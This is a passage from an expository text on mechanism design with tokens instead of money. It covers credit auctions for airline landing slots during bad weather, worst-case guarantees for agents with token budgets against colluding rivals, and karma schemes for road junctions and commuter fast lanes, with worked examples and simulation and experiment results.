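So far the planner has owned the goods and handed them out. Tokens are harder to use well when agents already hold rights to the goods and have to trade them. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies airlines whose landing slots become unusable when bad weather cuts an airport's capacity.

Each airline's claim shrinks in proportion to capacity. If capacity in an hour falls from 52 landings to 39, an airline with 6 slots keeps a claim to 4.5. At a price of 10 credits per slot, it pays 5 credits for the extra half slot if it lands 5 flights, and receives 15 credits if it lands 3. Unused credits carry over to later hours, so an airline that gives way now can buy more slots later.

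Kim and colleagues prove that no mechanism for such a market can always satisfy four conditions: trading is efficient, honesty is an equilibrium, no airline loses by taking part, and an airline that doesn't trade keeps at least its share of all credits. If airlines treat every credit as worth a fixed amount, credits act like money within the hour, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on bilateral trade applies.

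Under that theorem, an outsider can still make efficient trade possible with a subsidy. An airport authority could fund the subsidy by issuing new credits, but this would hurt airlines not involved in the trade. If an airline holds 30 of 100 credits and the authority issues 20 more to others, the airline's share falls from 30% to 25%. A token deficit therefore does harm, although a surplus, as the previous section explained, does not. The theorem concerns a single hour, so it doesn't contradict the results for many rounds, where honesty is only approximate.

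When traders pay with money, a truthful double auction avoids much of this problem by splitting them into two groups. Each group finds the price at which its own supply matches its demand, then trades at the other group's price, so no trader can influence the price they face. Swapping prices this way fails when traders have token budgets. Suppose an airline has 60 credits and asks for 3 extra slots because its own group's price is 20. If the other group's price is 30, it would need 90 credits.

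Kim and colleagues instead raise the price within each group until demand no longer exceeds supply, then use the lowest group price for everyone. Each airline has already stated an affordable demand at that price while prices were rising. In groups where demand still exceeds supply, each airline first gets the whole slots in its claim, if it wants them, and a random order decides who gets the rest.

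The change makes honesty only approximately optimal, because an airline in the lowest-priced group can influence the common price. An airline can gain from lying at most the largest benefit at stake multiplied by the probability that its report changes the price. If the benefit is 100 and the probability is 2%, the gain is at most 2. More groups can lower this probability, since other groups' prices limit one airline's influence, but smaller groups are also easier for one airline to influence. Kim and colleagues don't show which effect is stronger. They prove efficiency only for a single group in which every airline gets all it asks for at the common price, so using several groups to protect against lying loses that guarantee.

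Rising prices also work only if airlines want fewer slots as the price increases, which tokens don't ensure. Suppose the agent from the two-round example, for whom tokens beyond ten are worthless, has no tokens but holds two sessions worth 1 each to it. At a price of 5, it sells both to get ten tokens. At a price of 10, it needs to sell only one, so it keeps more sessions at the higher price. Kim and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the value of an extra credit falls as the balance grows, but not too quickly.

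They tested the auction in a simulation of arrivals at San Francisco International Airport on August 20, 2026, with 591 flights by 52 airlines. In the mild case, capacity fell by a quarter for four hours. In the severe case, the airport closed for two hours and then ran at half capacity for five. The table compares the usual practice, which assigns slots in schedule order, with four ways of distributing the initial credits.

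| Initial credits | Mild case: cost of delays | Severe case: total cost | Severe case: flights cancelled | Severe case: passengers on cancelled flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market, schedule order | $72,200 | $6.08 million | 30 | 4,000 |
| Equal for every airline | $42,500 | $5.00 million | 51 | 6,600 |
| By cost of a delay to all its flights | $25,900 | $5.40 million | 34 | 3,300 |
| By number of seats | $29,800 | $5.35 million | 31 | 2,700 |
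| By number of flights | $27,100 | $5.65 million | 33 | 4,100 |

The market lowers total costs under every distribution, by up to 64% in the mild case and by 7% to 18% in the severe one. Equal credits give the lowest cost in the severe case, but only by cancelling far more flights. The simulation counts a cancellation as a refund of $305 per passenger and leaves out rebooking, stranded crews and damage to an airline's reputation, so it probably makes equal credits look better than they are. The simulated airlines also bid according to their real costs, so the experiment shows what honest bidding could save but doesn't test whether airlines would bid honestly.

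## What a token budget guarantees its holder

The airlines in Kim and colleagues' simulation all bid honestly, and most of the results so far assume that agents at least reach an equilibrium. But a lab that has just received 100 tokens may want to know how much instrument time they will get it if the other labs act foolishly, spitefully or in collusion. Since 2021, computer scientists, many of them at Cornell University, have worked out fairly precise answers.

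### An agent's own best case

An agent's fair share, written α, is the fraction of the good that the designer wants the agent to have. The designer sets the shares independently of the mechanism, for instance by the size of each research group, and hands out the initial tokens in proportion to them. In this section there are as many tokens as rounds, so a lab with a 10% share of 1,000 rounds starts with 100 tokens. Spent tokens are not returned or redistributed.

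To say how well a lab does with its tokens, one needs a yardstick, and total value is not available. If Lab A puts its need at 5 and Lab B at 3, nothing fixes the units when neither pays money. Lab A could double all its numbers without changing a single decision. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compare each agent only with itself, using a benchmark that Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer devised in 2021. An agent's ideal utility is what it would get with no competitors at all, if it could take the instrument in no more than its fair share of rounds:

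v* = max E[V × ρ(V)], subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α

Here V is the agent's value in a round, ρ(V) is the probability that it takes a round of that value, and E is the average. The agent does best by taking its most valuable rounds until its share is used up. If a lab's values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and its share is 25%, it takes the rounds worth more than 7.5. These are worth 8.75 on average, so its ideal utility is 0.25 × 8.75, or about 2.19 per round. A rotation that gave it every fourth round would yield 1.25 per round.

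Agents usually can't all get their ideal utility at once. The two labs' work is worth 5 or 1 with equal probability, so each would ideally get half the rounds, all when its work is urgent, and average 2.5 per round. That would total 5, but no allocation can average more than 4. So each guarantee is for a fraction of the ideal. A strategy has a robust guarantee of one half, for example, if an agent that follows it gets at least half its ideal utility on average whatever the others do, even if they pool their tokens just to keep it off the instrument.

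Such a guarantee also limits how bad an equilibrium can be, since an agent getting less would switch to the strategy that guarantees more. When all agents have equal shares and the same distribution of values, it makes sense to add up their utilities, and their ideal utilities sum to at least the best possible total. If each agent is guaranteed half of its ideal utility, every equilibrium therefore reaches at least half of the best total. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best total to the worst equilibrium total, is then at most 2.

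*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem further by showing that the hardest case for any mechanism is an agent whose need is all or nothing and arises with probability α. Any other agent can label its most valuable rounds "needed" and the rest "not needed", then bid based only on the labels. Rivals can't tell which of the needed rounds are the most valuable, so winning half of them yields half the ideal utility on average. So it is enough to count the needed rounds a lab wins.

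### Half of the ideal

Suppose there are T rounds, each costing at least 2 tokens. A lab with share α bids 2 whenever it needs the instrument, until its tokens run out.

The other labs together hold (1 − α)T tokens, so at 2 tokens a round they can buy fewer than half the rounds. They don't know when the lab will need the instrument, so on average they take fewer than half of the αT rounds it needs, leaving more than αT/2 open. The lab's αT tokens are enough for exactly αT/2 rounds, so it wins about half of the rounds it needs, with some variation due to chance.

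Any price other than 2 tokens gives the lab a smaller guarantee. At a price of r tokens, rivals can block a fraction 1/r of the rounds, and the lab can pay for a fraction 1/r of the rounds it needs, so its guarantee is the smaller of 1 − 1/r and 1/r. The guarantee is a third at 1.5 tokens, because rivals can block two-thirds of the needed rounds, and also a third at 3 tokens, because the lab can pay for only a third of them.

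If every job takes a single round, the designer doesn't need to set a minimum price. If a lab bids 2 whenever it competes, its bids have the same effect, because anyone who wants to shut it out must bid at least 2, even in rounds when the lab doesn't bid. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved the one-half guarantee for the auction without a minimum price. Banerjee and colleagues needed the minimum price only for jobs that last several rounds.

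For long jobs, one half is also the most that any mechanism can guarantee to everyone. Suppose 100 labs each have a 1% share of an instrument, every job takes 1,000 rounds, and a request that can't start at once is lost. Each lab gets a new job, on average, 99,000 rounds after its last one finished, so a lab on its own would use the instrument 1% of the time. With 100 such labs, a job comes up after about 990 idle rounds. The instrument is then busy for 1,000 rounds, idle for about 990, and so on. No mechanism can shorten the idle periods, because no requests are waiting, so the labs together get at most about half of their ideal.

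### Bidding at random

For jobs of one round, the lab can do better than a fixed bid, which tells rivals exactly what they have to beat. If the lab always bids 2 or more, its tokens cover at most half its needed rounds. If it always bids less than 2, rivals can slightly outbid it in more than half of all rounds.

In the strategy from Lin, Hall and colleagues, the lab draws a fresh bid for each round it needs, uniformly at random between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) tokens. Suppose the lab's share is small, so its rivals hold nearly one token per round, and the rivals bid the same amount every time until they run out.

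| Rivals' bid | Share of rounds they can afford | Lab's chance of winning meanwhile | Needed rounds the lab wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 59% |
| 2.41 | 41% | 0% | 59% |

When rivals bid higher, they outbid the lab more often but run out of tokens sooner. These effects cancel because the lab spreads its bids evenly. If rivals bid b, the lab wins a fraction 1 − F(b)/b of the rounds it needs, where F(b) is the probability that its own bid is below b. Here F(b) is b/2.41, so the fraction is always 1 − 1/2.41, which equals 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

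The lab would like to bid even higher, but it doesn't have enough tokens. Against rivals who always bid 1, it wins 59% of its needed rounds and spends an average of 1.71 tokens per win. That comes to one token per needed round, which uses up its whole budget. Lin, Hall and colleagues prove that rivals can't do much better by varying their bids, and that no strategy that draws every bid from one fixed distribution can guarantee more than 0.6. A lab has to bid high quite often to withstand rivals who bid high, and rivals who bid low can then drain its tokens.

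### A price that depends on how many ask

The competitive-subsidy mechanism of Lin and colleagues raises the guarantee above 0.6. A draw picks the winner from the k labs that ask, and the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens. A lab that asks only in its needed rounds wins at least 5/8 of them, or 62.5%. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the lab's tokens last to the end, and is easiest to follow for a lab with a small share.

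Suppose the lab doesn't run out of tokens. If k rivals ask, its chance of winning drops from 1 to 1/(k + 1), a loss of k/(k + 1) of a win. In nearly every round the lab isn't asking, and whichever rival wins spends 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens. Taking away one win therefore uses 8/3 of the rivals' tokens, however many of them ask at a time. They have about one token per round, so on average they can lower the lab's chance by at most 3/8.

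Now suppose the lab's tokens run out. Its number of wins then depends on how many tokens it spends per win: 1.33 if nobody else asks, 1.78 if one rival does, and 2 if two do. Rivals can raise this amount only by asking, which uses their own tokens. The most damaging plan within their budget is for one rival to ask in three-quarters of the rounds. This uses 0.75 × 1.33 tokens per round, which is everything they have. In a needed round the lab wins with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2, which is 5/8 again. It spends one token per needed round on average, so its tokens run out just as the game ends.

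With a scale factor of b, the guarantee is 1 − 1/b if the lab's tokens last and 5/(3b) if they run out. Both equal 0.625 at b = 8/3. A lower scale factor lets other labs block the lab with fewer tokens, and a higher one makes it run out of tokens sooner. Lin and colleagues searched numerically through other rules for setting the price from the number of labs asking, and found none that gave this simple strategy a guarantee above 0.625.

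### Why nobody can guarantee more than about 63%

The remaining gap is small, because a simple count puts a ceiling on what any mechanism can offer to everyone. Let each of n labs have a share of 1/n and need the instrument in a given round with probability 1/n, independently of the rest. Each lab's ideal is to win every needed round, so the ideals add up to one win per round. But in some rounds nobody needs the instrument, and in others several labs need it and only one can have it. A useful win happens only when at least one lab has a need, which has probability

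1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

This is 75% for two labs and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as the group grows. Even an allocator who knew all the needs in advance couldn't give every lab more. With unequal shares, the same count gives one minus the product of (1 − α) across all labs.

The count shows that some lab must fall short, but not how rivals could hold down a particular lab. Lin, Hall and colleagues give a method for the token auction. The rivals bid nothing in 37% of rounds and otherwise draw bids of up to about 2.4 tokens, averaging one token over all rounds. They choose the probabilities of these bids so that the lab's chance of winning is always 0.368 plus 0.264 times its average payment per needed round. Each token the lab spends therefore adds the same chance of winning, whether it bids high or low. A lab with a small share has one token to spend per needed round, so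 it wins 63.2% of those rounds however it spends its tokens.

### Csóka's fair floor

The 0.6 limit applies to a lab that bids in the same manner from start to finish. Csóka lets the bids react to the lab's balance and to the time left, and shows that this is enough to close the gap in the plain auction where winners pay their own bids. Against any coalition, an agent with share α and distribution of values D can secure, per round, very nearly

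φ(α, D) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) u^(1/α − 1) du

as the number of rounds grows. Csóka calls this the fair floor. In the formula, u is a round's rank among the agent's own rounds, from 0 for the least valuable to 1 for the most, and Q(u) is the value at that rank. The other factor is a weight that favours high ranks. With a 10% share it is u⁹, so a middling round counts for 0.2% of its value and the very best for all of it.

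The weights come from an imaginary allocation that compares needs only by rank, adjusted for each lab's share. When shares are equal, u⁹ is the probability that nine other labs all have a lower-ranked need than yours. In that case, the floor is what your lab would get if all the others were copies of it and the good always went to whichever lab valued it most.

For the two labs with values of 5 or 1, Csóka's bound gives each a floor of 2, half of the efficient total of 4. A guarantee of half the ideal would give each lab only 1.25, less than the 1.5 it would get from a coin toss, so Csóka's bound is more useful here. It also means that when agents have equal shares and identical distributions, every equilibrium approaches full efficiency, because the floors add up to the efficient total.

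What does the strategy look like? If a lab's values are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, its bid works out as

u × (1 + α) × (tokens left in the whole system ÷ rounds left)

where α is now its current share of the remaining tokens. With a 10% share and one token left per round, it bids 1.1 tokens in its best rounds and 0.55 in a middling one. If rivals overspend, the lab's share of the remaining tokens rises and its bids adjust. For an all-or-nothing need, the strategy again picks bids at random, starting between 0 and about 2.3 tokens for a lab with a 10% share.

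The proof treats all the rivals as one opponent with a pooled budget. This works only because winners pay their own bids. In a second-price auction, rivals could push up one another's payments and waste tokens that a single opponent would have kept.

The floor reaches the 1 − 1/e ceiling. For an agent that needs the good with probability α and is indifferent otherwise, the formula gives a floor of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/α) of its ideal. With ten equal labs this is 65%, the most that any mechanism could give them all. For small shares it approaches 63.2%, and since all-or-nothing need is the worst case, no agent's floor is lower than that. Most agents should do much better. A lab with a 10% share and values spread evenly from 0 upwards has a floor of 96% of its ideal. When shares are unequal, the floor can fall slightly short of the ceiling. With shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the ceiling is 72%, but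 the two smaller labs are guaranteed only 68%.

Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, proves that no allocation rule can give every agent more than 1.283 times its fair floor. Any equilibrium of the token auction gives each agent at least its floor in the long run, so no other rule could make all of them better off by more than about 28%. This bounds how much an equilibrium can waste when values can't be added up across agents.

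A simpler argument gives a weaker bound. Under any rule, at least one agent receives no more than its fair share of rounds, and such an agent can't get more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times its floor. Considering all the agents together gives the sharper bound, but even that doesn't exclude the possibility that another rule could help some agents a great deal and others little.

### Ten labs and a thousand rounds

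Ten labs have equal shares, and each needs the instrument in one round out of ten on average, independently of the others. Each lab starts with 100 tokens to use over 1,000 rounds, and its ideal is 100 useful wins. The table shows what one lab can secure if the other nine conspire against it, and what each lab gets if all ten follow the same strategy.

| Rule and strategy | Useful wins against a conspiracy | Useful wins if everyone follows it |
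|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 10 | 10 |
| Auction, always bid 2 when in need | 50 | 50 |
| Auction, random bid up to 2.41 | 59 | 65 |
| Competitive subsidy, ask when in need | 62.5 | 65 |
| Auction, bids that react to balance and time | 65 | 65 |

Rotation does badly because only a tenth of a lab's 100 turns come when it needs them. Bidding 2 gives a lab no more than 50 useful turns, even among friendly labs, since 1,000 tokens buy only 500 rounds at that price. Lin, Hall and colleagues simulated the two bidding strategies for groups of 2 to 30 labs over 100,000 rounds. Random bids brought every lab close to the theoretical maximum.

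All these numbers are long-run averages, and results over 1,000 rounds can differ from them. The difference is slight for the simplest strategy. If rivals block the first 450 rounds at 2 tokens each, chance variation in the lab's needs lowers its expected wins from 50 to about 49.

The figure of 65 is much less secure. Csóka proves that the shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when an agent has finitely many possible values, but the constants in the proof are enormous. In this example, the proven limit on the shortfall exceeds the floor itself until roughly 300 million rounds have passed. The real shortfall is probably far smaller, but for a university sharing a microscope, 62.5 from a rule that needs only yes-or-no answers seems the better choice.

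### When the protective strategy is also an equilibrium

A strategy designed for the worst case can be a poor response to reasonable competitors. Suppose the other nine labs all bid 2 when they need the instrument. The tenth could win half of the rounds it needs by bidding 2.01, and bid 0.01 in the rest. The low bids win whenever no other lab needs the instrument, which happens 39% of the time. The tenth lab would get about 69 useful wins instead of 50. So the safe strategy isn't an equilibrium, and it's hard to predict what labs would do.

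A simpler rule, max-min sharing, does not avoid the problem. It uses no auction and gives the good to the agent, among those who ask, that has won least so far relative to its fair share. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos showed that it, too, guarantees half the ideal, and more when needs are less extreme. But Chido Onyeze and colleagues found in 2025 that, even with two agents, it has no equilibrium in which each agent asks whenever its value exceeds a fixed threshold.

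*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanism in which one simple strategy is both safe and an equilibrium. Each agent gets roughly αT tokens and spends one each time it asks, whether or not it wins. If several agents ask, the mechanism picks one using fixed odds. As in the all-pay auction described earlier, Lab A can't drain Lab B's tokens, and each token Lab A spends gives it the same chance of winning in every round. Lab A does best by asking in its most valuable rounds, as often as its fair share allows.

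The odds are where the mechanism protects small agents. Suppose Lab A has a 20% share and Lab B 80%. If an even coin decided when both ask, Lab A would win 60% of the rounds it asks for and Lab B 90%, because Lab A nearly always has competition and Lab B rarely does. If instead Lab A wins 80% of the ties, each lab wins 84% of its requests:

- Lab A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84
- Lab B: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

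This is also the ceiling for these shares, and with two agents it holds even if the other is hostile.

With more agents, the designer has to set odds for every possible combination of askers. A 1991 theorem by Kim Border shows that overall chances of winning are achievable as long as no group of agents wins a larger share of rounds than the share in which at least one of its members asks. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues use it to show that some odds bring every agent to the ceiling in equilibrium. Their main technical work is choosing odds among these that also protect an agent when its rivals conspire against it. With three or more agents, these odds guarantee only slightly more than half the ideal. In the ten-lab example, the rivals would ask one at a time and cover 900 rounds, so the lab would win 10 of its needed rounds unopposed and half of the other 90, for a total of 55.

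Competitive subsidies can achieve both aims with a better worst case. With many equal agents, the small price rise described earlier lowers the guarantee from 62.5% to 61%, and in equilibrium everyone reaches the 63% ceiling. This also requires a rule that each agent ask at least about as often as its fair share. Otherwise a lab with few needs could gain by staying away. The other labs would then win more often and run out of tokens sooner, leaving it with the instrument to itself.

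### Goods that several agents can use at once

All of this assumes that only one agent can benefit in each round. When several can benefit, as when many research groups use the same night's telescope data, an agent's ideal utility can be far too low a benchmark. Suppose ten groups with equal shares have enough tokens between them to collect data on 100 nights. Each group's ideal utility is the value of its 10 best nights. But three groups that want the same nights could pool their tokens to collect data on 30 of them, and all three could use the data.

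*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* instead uses the core, a test from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents could use its combined share of the capacity to choose its own nights and make every member better off. In the example, this requires that no choice of 30 nights would suit all three groups better.

The mechanism takes a one-off rule for sharing the cost of a public good and runs it every round with tokens. The simplest such rule collects the data if the bids add up to the cost, and charges agents in proportion to their bids. If agents can only scale all their values up or down, this rule has an equilibrium that comes as close to the core as chance allows. But agents with more strategies available can free-ride by bidding low when they expect others to cover the cost. Truthful cost-sharing rules remove this incentive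 and give an approximate equilibrium against any strategy, but the outcome is farther from the core. The distance, which is zero in the core itself, is at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This bound is 0.5 for two agents and about 1.9 for ten.

This promise is weaker than the others because it describes one equilibrium, in which every group paces its spending to last until the end, rather than what a group can secure against hostile neighbours. If most groups instead spend their tokens early, the rest have nobody to share costs with later and may do best to spend early as well.

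### What a small share protects

For goods that only one agent can use at a time, the fraction an agent can secure doesn't depend on how large its rivals are. A lab with 10% of the tokens has the same guarantee against one lab with 90% as against nine with 10% each. Real wealth doesn't matter either, so a money-poor lab and a money-rich one with equal token shares have the same guarantee. A lab with a small share also wins rounds it values highly. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the fair floor is 9.1 per round won for a lab with a 10% share, but 6.7 for a lab with 50%, which also wins more rounds of ordinary value. Doubling a share from 10% to 20% therefore raises the floor by only 83%.

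But the shares are set outside the mechanism, and no mechanism in this section corrects bad ones. If a lab has urgent work in 30% of rounds and a 10% share, its ideal utility counts only a third of that work, and the guarantee covers perhaps 63% of that third. A rival with trivial needs and a 50% share is guaranteed the same fraction of its own ideal utility. The benchmark doesn't compare agents' needs, so it doesn't reflect that the first lab is worse off. If the designer assigns shares by size or prestige, larger or more prestigious agents will get larger guarantees, whatever their needs.

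Short horizons also weaken the guarantee most for agents with small shares. A lab with a 1% share of 100 rounds has one token, so it can't buy a round at a minimum price of 2, and its guarantee of half the ideal amounts to nothing. The random-bidding strategy doesn't help, since it stops bidding once the balance is below 2.41. Under competitive subsidies the lab could win once, because that mechanism lets an agent with any tokens left go into debt for its last win.

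The more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if rivals cannot foresee when the lab needs the instrument. In the ten-lab example, suppose the other nine learn in advance which 100 rounds it needs, perhaps because it always works towards the same conference deadline. They can spend all 900 of their tokens on those rounds, bidding 9 in each. The lab's 100 tokens then win about 11 rounds, little better than a rotation. Needs that many labs share at the same time, or that persist from one round to the next, cause a milder form of the same problem, because the other labs' bids are no longer independent of this lab's needs. Csóka's earlier mechanism, in which agents report at the outset how their needs arise, covers needs that persist for a while, though with larger losses along the way.

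## Karma: tokens that pass from those who win to those who yield

The robust guarantees in the previous section rely on token budgets issued only once. A karma system can run indefinitely because agents earn tokens when they yield and spend them when they go first. Elokda and colleagues set out the basic theory in 2022.

### One round of karma

Suppose drivers meet in random pairs at narrow junctions where only one can go first. In karma papers, an agent's urgency is its value in a given round, so a driver with urgency 5 loses 5 by having to wait. Each driver knows only their own urgency and token balance, and submits a sealed bid in whole tokens, up to that balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays their bid, and a coin toss settles ties. At the end of the round, the operator shares the payments equally among all drivers, including those who went first.

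The table follows six drivers through a round in which A meets B, C meets D and E meets F.

| Driver | Balance | Urgency | Bid | Outcome | Pays | Refund | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 6 | goes first | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 2 | waits | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 3 | goes first | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 1 | waits | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 2 | waits | 0 | 2 | 4 |
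| F | 14 | 1 | 3 | goes first | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 54 | | | | 12 | 12 | 54 |

A gets through the junction because A's trip is urgent. E's trip is just as urgent, but E has only two tokens, so F goes first even though F's trip could have waited. Most of the efficiency that karma loses comes from meetings like the one between E and F.

Each balance follows the equation

new balance = old balance − payment + refund

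Each driver's refund is the average payment across all drivers, so the average balance stays at 9 whatever the drivers bid. If the average payment isn't a whole number, say 2.4, the operator can give 3 tokens to a random 40% of drivers and 2 to the rest.

### Bids and balances that reproduce each other

A driver's best bid depends on how much others bid, which depends on how many tokens they hold, which depends on how everyone has been bidding. Karma theory therefore uses a stationary Nash equilibrium, which determines bids and token balances together. It consists of a bidding policy and a distribution. The policy gives a bid for every combination of urgency and balance, and the distribution gives the share of agents in each combination. When everyone follows the policy, no agent can gain by departing from it alone, and the distribution stays the same from day to day.

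To find the best bid, an agent with urgency u and balance k solves

V(u, k) = max over b of [ −u × P(wait | b) + δ × E V(u′, k′) ]

Here b is the bid, V is the agent's total prospects, u′ and k′ are the next round's urgency and balance, E is the average, and δ, the discount factor, is the weight on the next round relative to this one. A higher bid makes waiting less likely this round but leaves fewer tokens for later rounds.

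A simple policy shows how a distribution can reproduce itself. Suppose half of all drivers are urgent on any day, everyone bids one token when urgent and nothing otherwise, and the winner's token goes straight to the other driver. If the average balance is about 7, the distribution stays put when 10% of drivers have no tokens, 11.6% have one, and each higher balance is 13% rarer than the one below it. Every day, 4.5% of all drivers then climb from zero tokens to one, and another 4.5% drop from one to zero. An urgent driver has no token one time in ten and must rely on the coin toss, so the wrong driver goes first in 5% of the meetings where only one is urgent. With an average balance of about 14.5, only 5% of drivers have no tokens. (Whether drivers would want to follow this policy is a separate matter, which depends on their patience.)

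Elokda and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every average balance. They assume a population so large that no single agent affects the distribution, a finite number of urgency levels, a discount factor below 1, and urgency that doesn't depend on past outcomes or on other agents.

The proof relies heavily on the conservation of tokens. It maps each pair of distribution and policy to the next day's distribution and the agents' best replies, then applies a fixed-point theorem to find a pair that maps to itself. The theorem does not apply if some agents' balances can grow without limit. A fixed average rules this out, because if the average is 10, at most 1% of agents can hold 1,000 tokens or more. Conservation keeps the average at 10 from one day to the next. If the operator instead gave everyone an extra token every day, the average would keep rising and no distribution could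 repeat.

The theorem leaves open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether agents would find it by trial and error.

### Why patience matters

The theorem proves only that an equilibrium exists, so the evidence that karma is efficient comes from computed equilibria. In the main example of Elokda and colleagues, urgency is usually 1 and occasionally 10, and agents can usually tell a day ahead that an urgent day is coming, as with a trip to the airport. When agents hold an average of 10 tokens each, they bid well below their balance and bid more when their urgency is high. Those short of tokens bid zero on the day before an urgent one.

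Agents who care only about today bid all their tokens. When payments go directly to the other driver, one agent ends up with all the tokens, and a coin toss decides each meeting between the others. More patient agents save, so fewer of them are short of tokens on an urgent day. In simulations of 200 agents with 1,000 meetings each, patient agents came close to the result of an allocator who knows everyone's urgency, and the benefits were spread more evenly than under that allocator. Sharing payments among everybody did better than direct payment at every level of patience, because the refund keeps balances away from zero, but the difference was small when agents were patient.

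However, when agents are infinitely patient (a discount factor of exactly 1), they bid one token when their need is urgent and nothing otherwise, no matter how many tokens they hold. Many urgent agents then have no tokens, and some agents win far more often than others.

In their 2025 overview, Elokda and colleagues also show that, under conditions they call natural, karma equilibria maximise long-run Nash welfare, the product of all agents' average benefits. Doubling all of one agent's benefit numbers would double this product for every allocation, so the best allocation would stay the same. Nash welfare, like ideal utility, therefore needs no common unit of benefit.

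### CARMA: a fast lane that takes only tokens

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applies karma to a morning commute. In the main simulations, 9,000 commuters who all want to arrive at the same time must pass a bottleneck with a capacity of 60 vehicles per minute. The scheme turns a fifth of this capacity into a fast lane without queues. Each commuter chooses a departure time and bids tokens for the fast lane at that time. The highest bidders fill the lane and give up the tokens they bid, while everyone else takes the slow lane. At the end of the day, commuters share these tokens equally.

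The model gives a commuter a penalty of 6.4 for each hour of queueing, 4 for each hour of arriving early and 16 for each hour of arriving late, all multiplied by that day's urgency. Without intervention, the queue grows until every departure time has the same total penalty, 8 times the commuter's urgency. Half of that comes from queueing, so the penalty in the fast lane, which has no queue, averages 4 times urgency. In the slow lane it is still 8 times urgency, because the fast lane takes up a fifth of both the capacity and the traffic.

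Elokda and colleagues prove two results about fairness. One concerns rich and poor commuters who have the same pattern of ordinary and urgent days but value an hour at different amounts of money. Multiplying all of a commuter's costs by ten doesn't change their best bid, since tokens can't buy anything else. So there is an equilibrium in which rich and poor bid alike and have the same cost relative to their own average urgency. Other, less equal equilibria may exist, but in all of them the gap between rich and poor shrinks to zero as commuters become more patient.

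The other result allows commuters to differ in how often their trips are urgent and how urgent those trips are. In every equilibrium, each type has a lower long-run cost than without any intervention. A commuter's cost on any day is at most 8 times their urgency, and it is always lower in the fast lane, which the equal refund lets everyone use now and then.

Both proofs assume that everyone wants to arrive at the same time, that everyone gives queueing, earliness and lateness the same relative weights, and that a very large population bids optimally. They guarantee a gain only over doing nothing, so they don't show that karma is better than a toll.

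Elokda and colleagues make that comparison with simulations. When all commuters have urgency 6 on one day in five and 1 on the others, karma and the optimal toll on the fast lane both reduce average queueing by 20% and average travel cost by about 30%. Under the toll, urgent commuters take the fast lane and their cost halves from 48 to 24, so the average falls from 16 to 11.2. Setting this toll requires knowing how urgent commuters are, while karma achieves nearly the same result without anyone reporting their urgency.

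Now suppose a fifth of commuters are rich and always value time at 6, while the rest always value it at 1. Under the toll, the rich fill the fast lane every day, and the poor queue for 37 minutes on average, as before. Under karma, rich and poor commuters each use the fast lane one day in five, and everyone's cost falls by a tenth.

But these figures leave out the toll payments. In this example a rich commuter pays an average toll of 24, which equals what the fast lane saves them, so the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. The revenue comes to 4.8 per commuter per day. If the road authority shared it equally, a poor commuter's daily cost would be 3.2, against 7.2 under karma and 8 with no intervention. A rich commuter's would be 43.2, the same as under karma. Karma is therefore better for the poor than a toll if the authority keeps the revenue, but worse if the authority shares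 it equally.

Karma has a clearer advantage when people differ in their pattern of urgent days. Elokda and colleagues simulate four types of people with the same average urgency, ranging from those with rare but very urgent days to those whose days are all equally urgent. Under the toll, people whose days are all equally urgent never get into the fast lane, whereas karma benefits every type. People with the rarest urgent days queue longest under karma but have the lowest travel cost, because they save their tokens for those days.

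The refund can also influence when people travel. One version gives four times as many tokens to the earliest and latest travellers as to those who leave in the middle of the rush. In simulation, it reduced average queueing by 36% and travel cost by 16% compared with the optimal toll. That toll applies only to the fast lane, while the refund also spreads out departures on the slow lane, so a money scheme with similar refunds might do as well.

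### The experiment with 400 people

These simulations all assume that people bid as the equilibrium requires. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested how real people bid, using 400 participants from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The participants played in 20 groups of 20. Each person started with 9 tokens, could hold at most 18, and played 5 practice rounds and 50 real ones. In every round the software paired them at random, showed them their urgency and balance, and gave them ten seconds to bid. The winner's score rose by their urgency, and the group shared the token payments. Participants earned more money for higher scores.

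The "low stake" groups had urgency 5 half the time and 1 otherwise. The "high stake" groups had urgency 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both patterns average 3, so a coin toss yields the same average score in each. Half the groups could bid any number of tokens, and the other half could bid only zero or half their balance. Five groups played each of the four combinations of stakes and bidding rule.

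The table shows how much the groups gained over a coin toss. The possible gain is what an allocator who knew everyone's urgency would achieve over the same baseline. With low stakes, for example, the more urgent of two people has an average urgency of 4, compared with 3 for a person chosen by coin toss.

| Urgency and bidding | Possible gain | Average gain | Lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
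| Low stake, two bids | 33% | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% |
| Low stake, any bid | 33% | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% |
| High stake, two bids | 50% | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% |
| High stake, any bid | 50% | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% |

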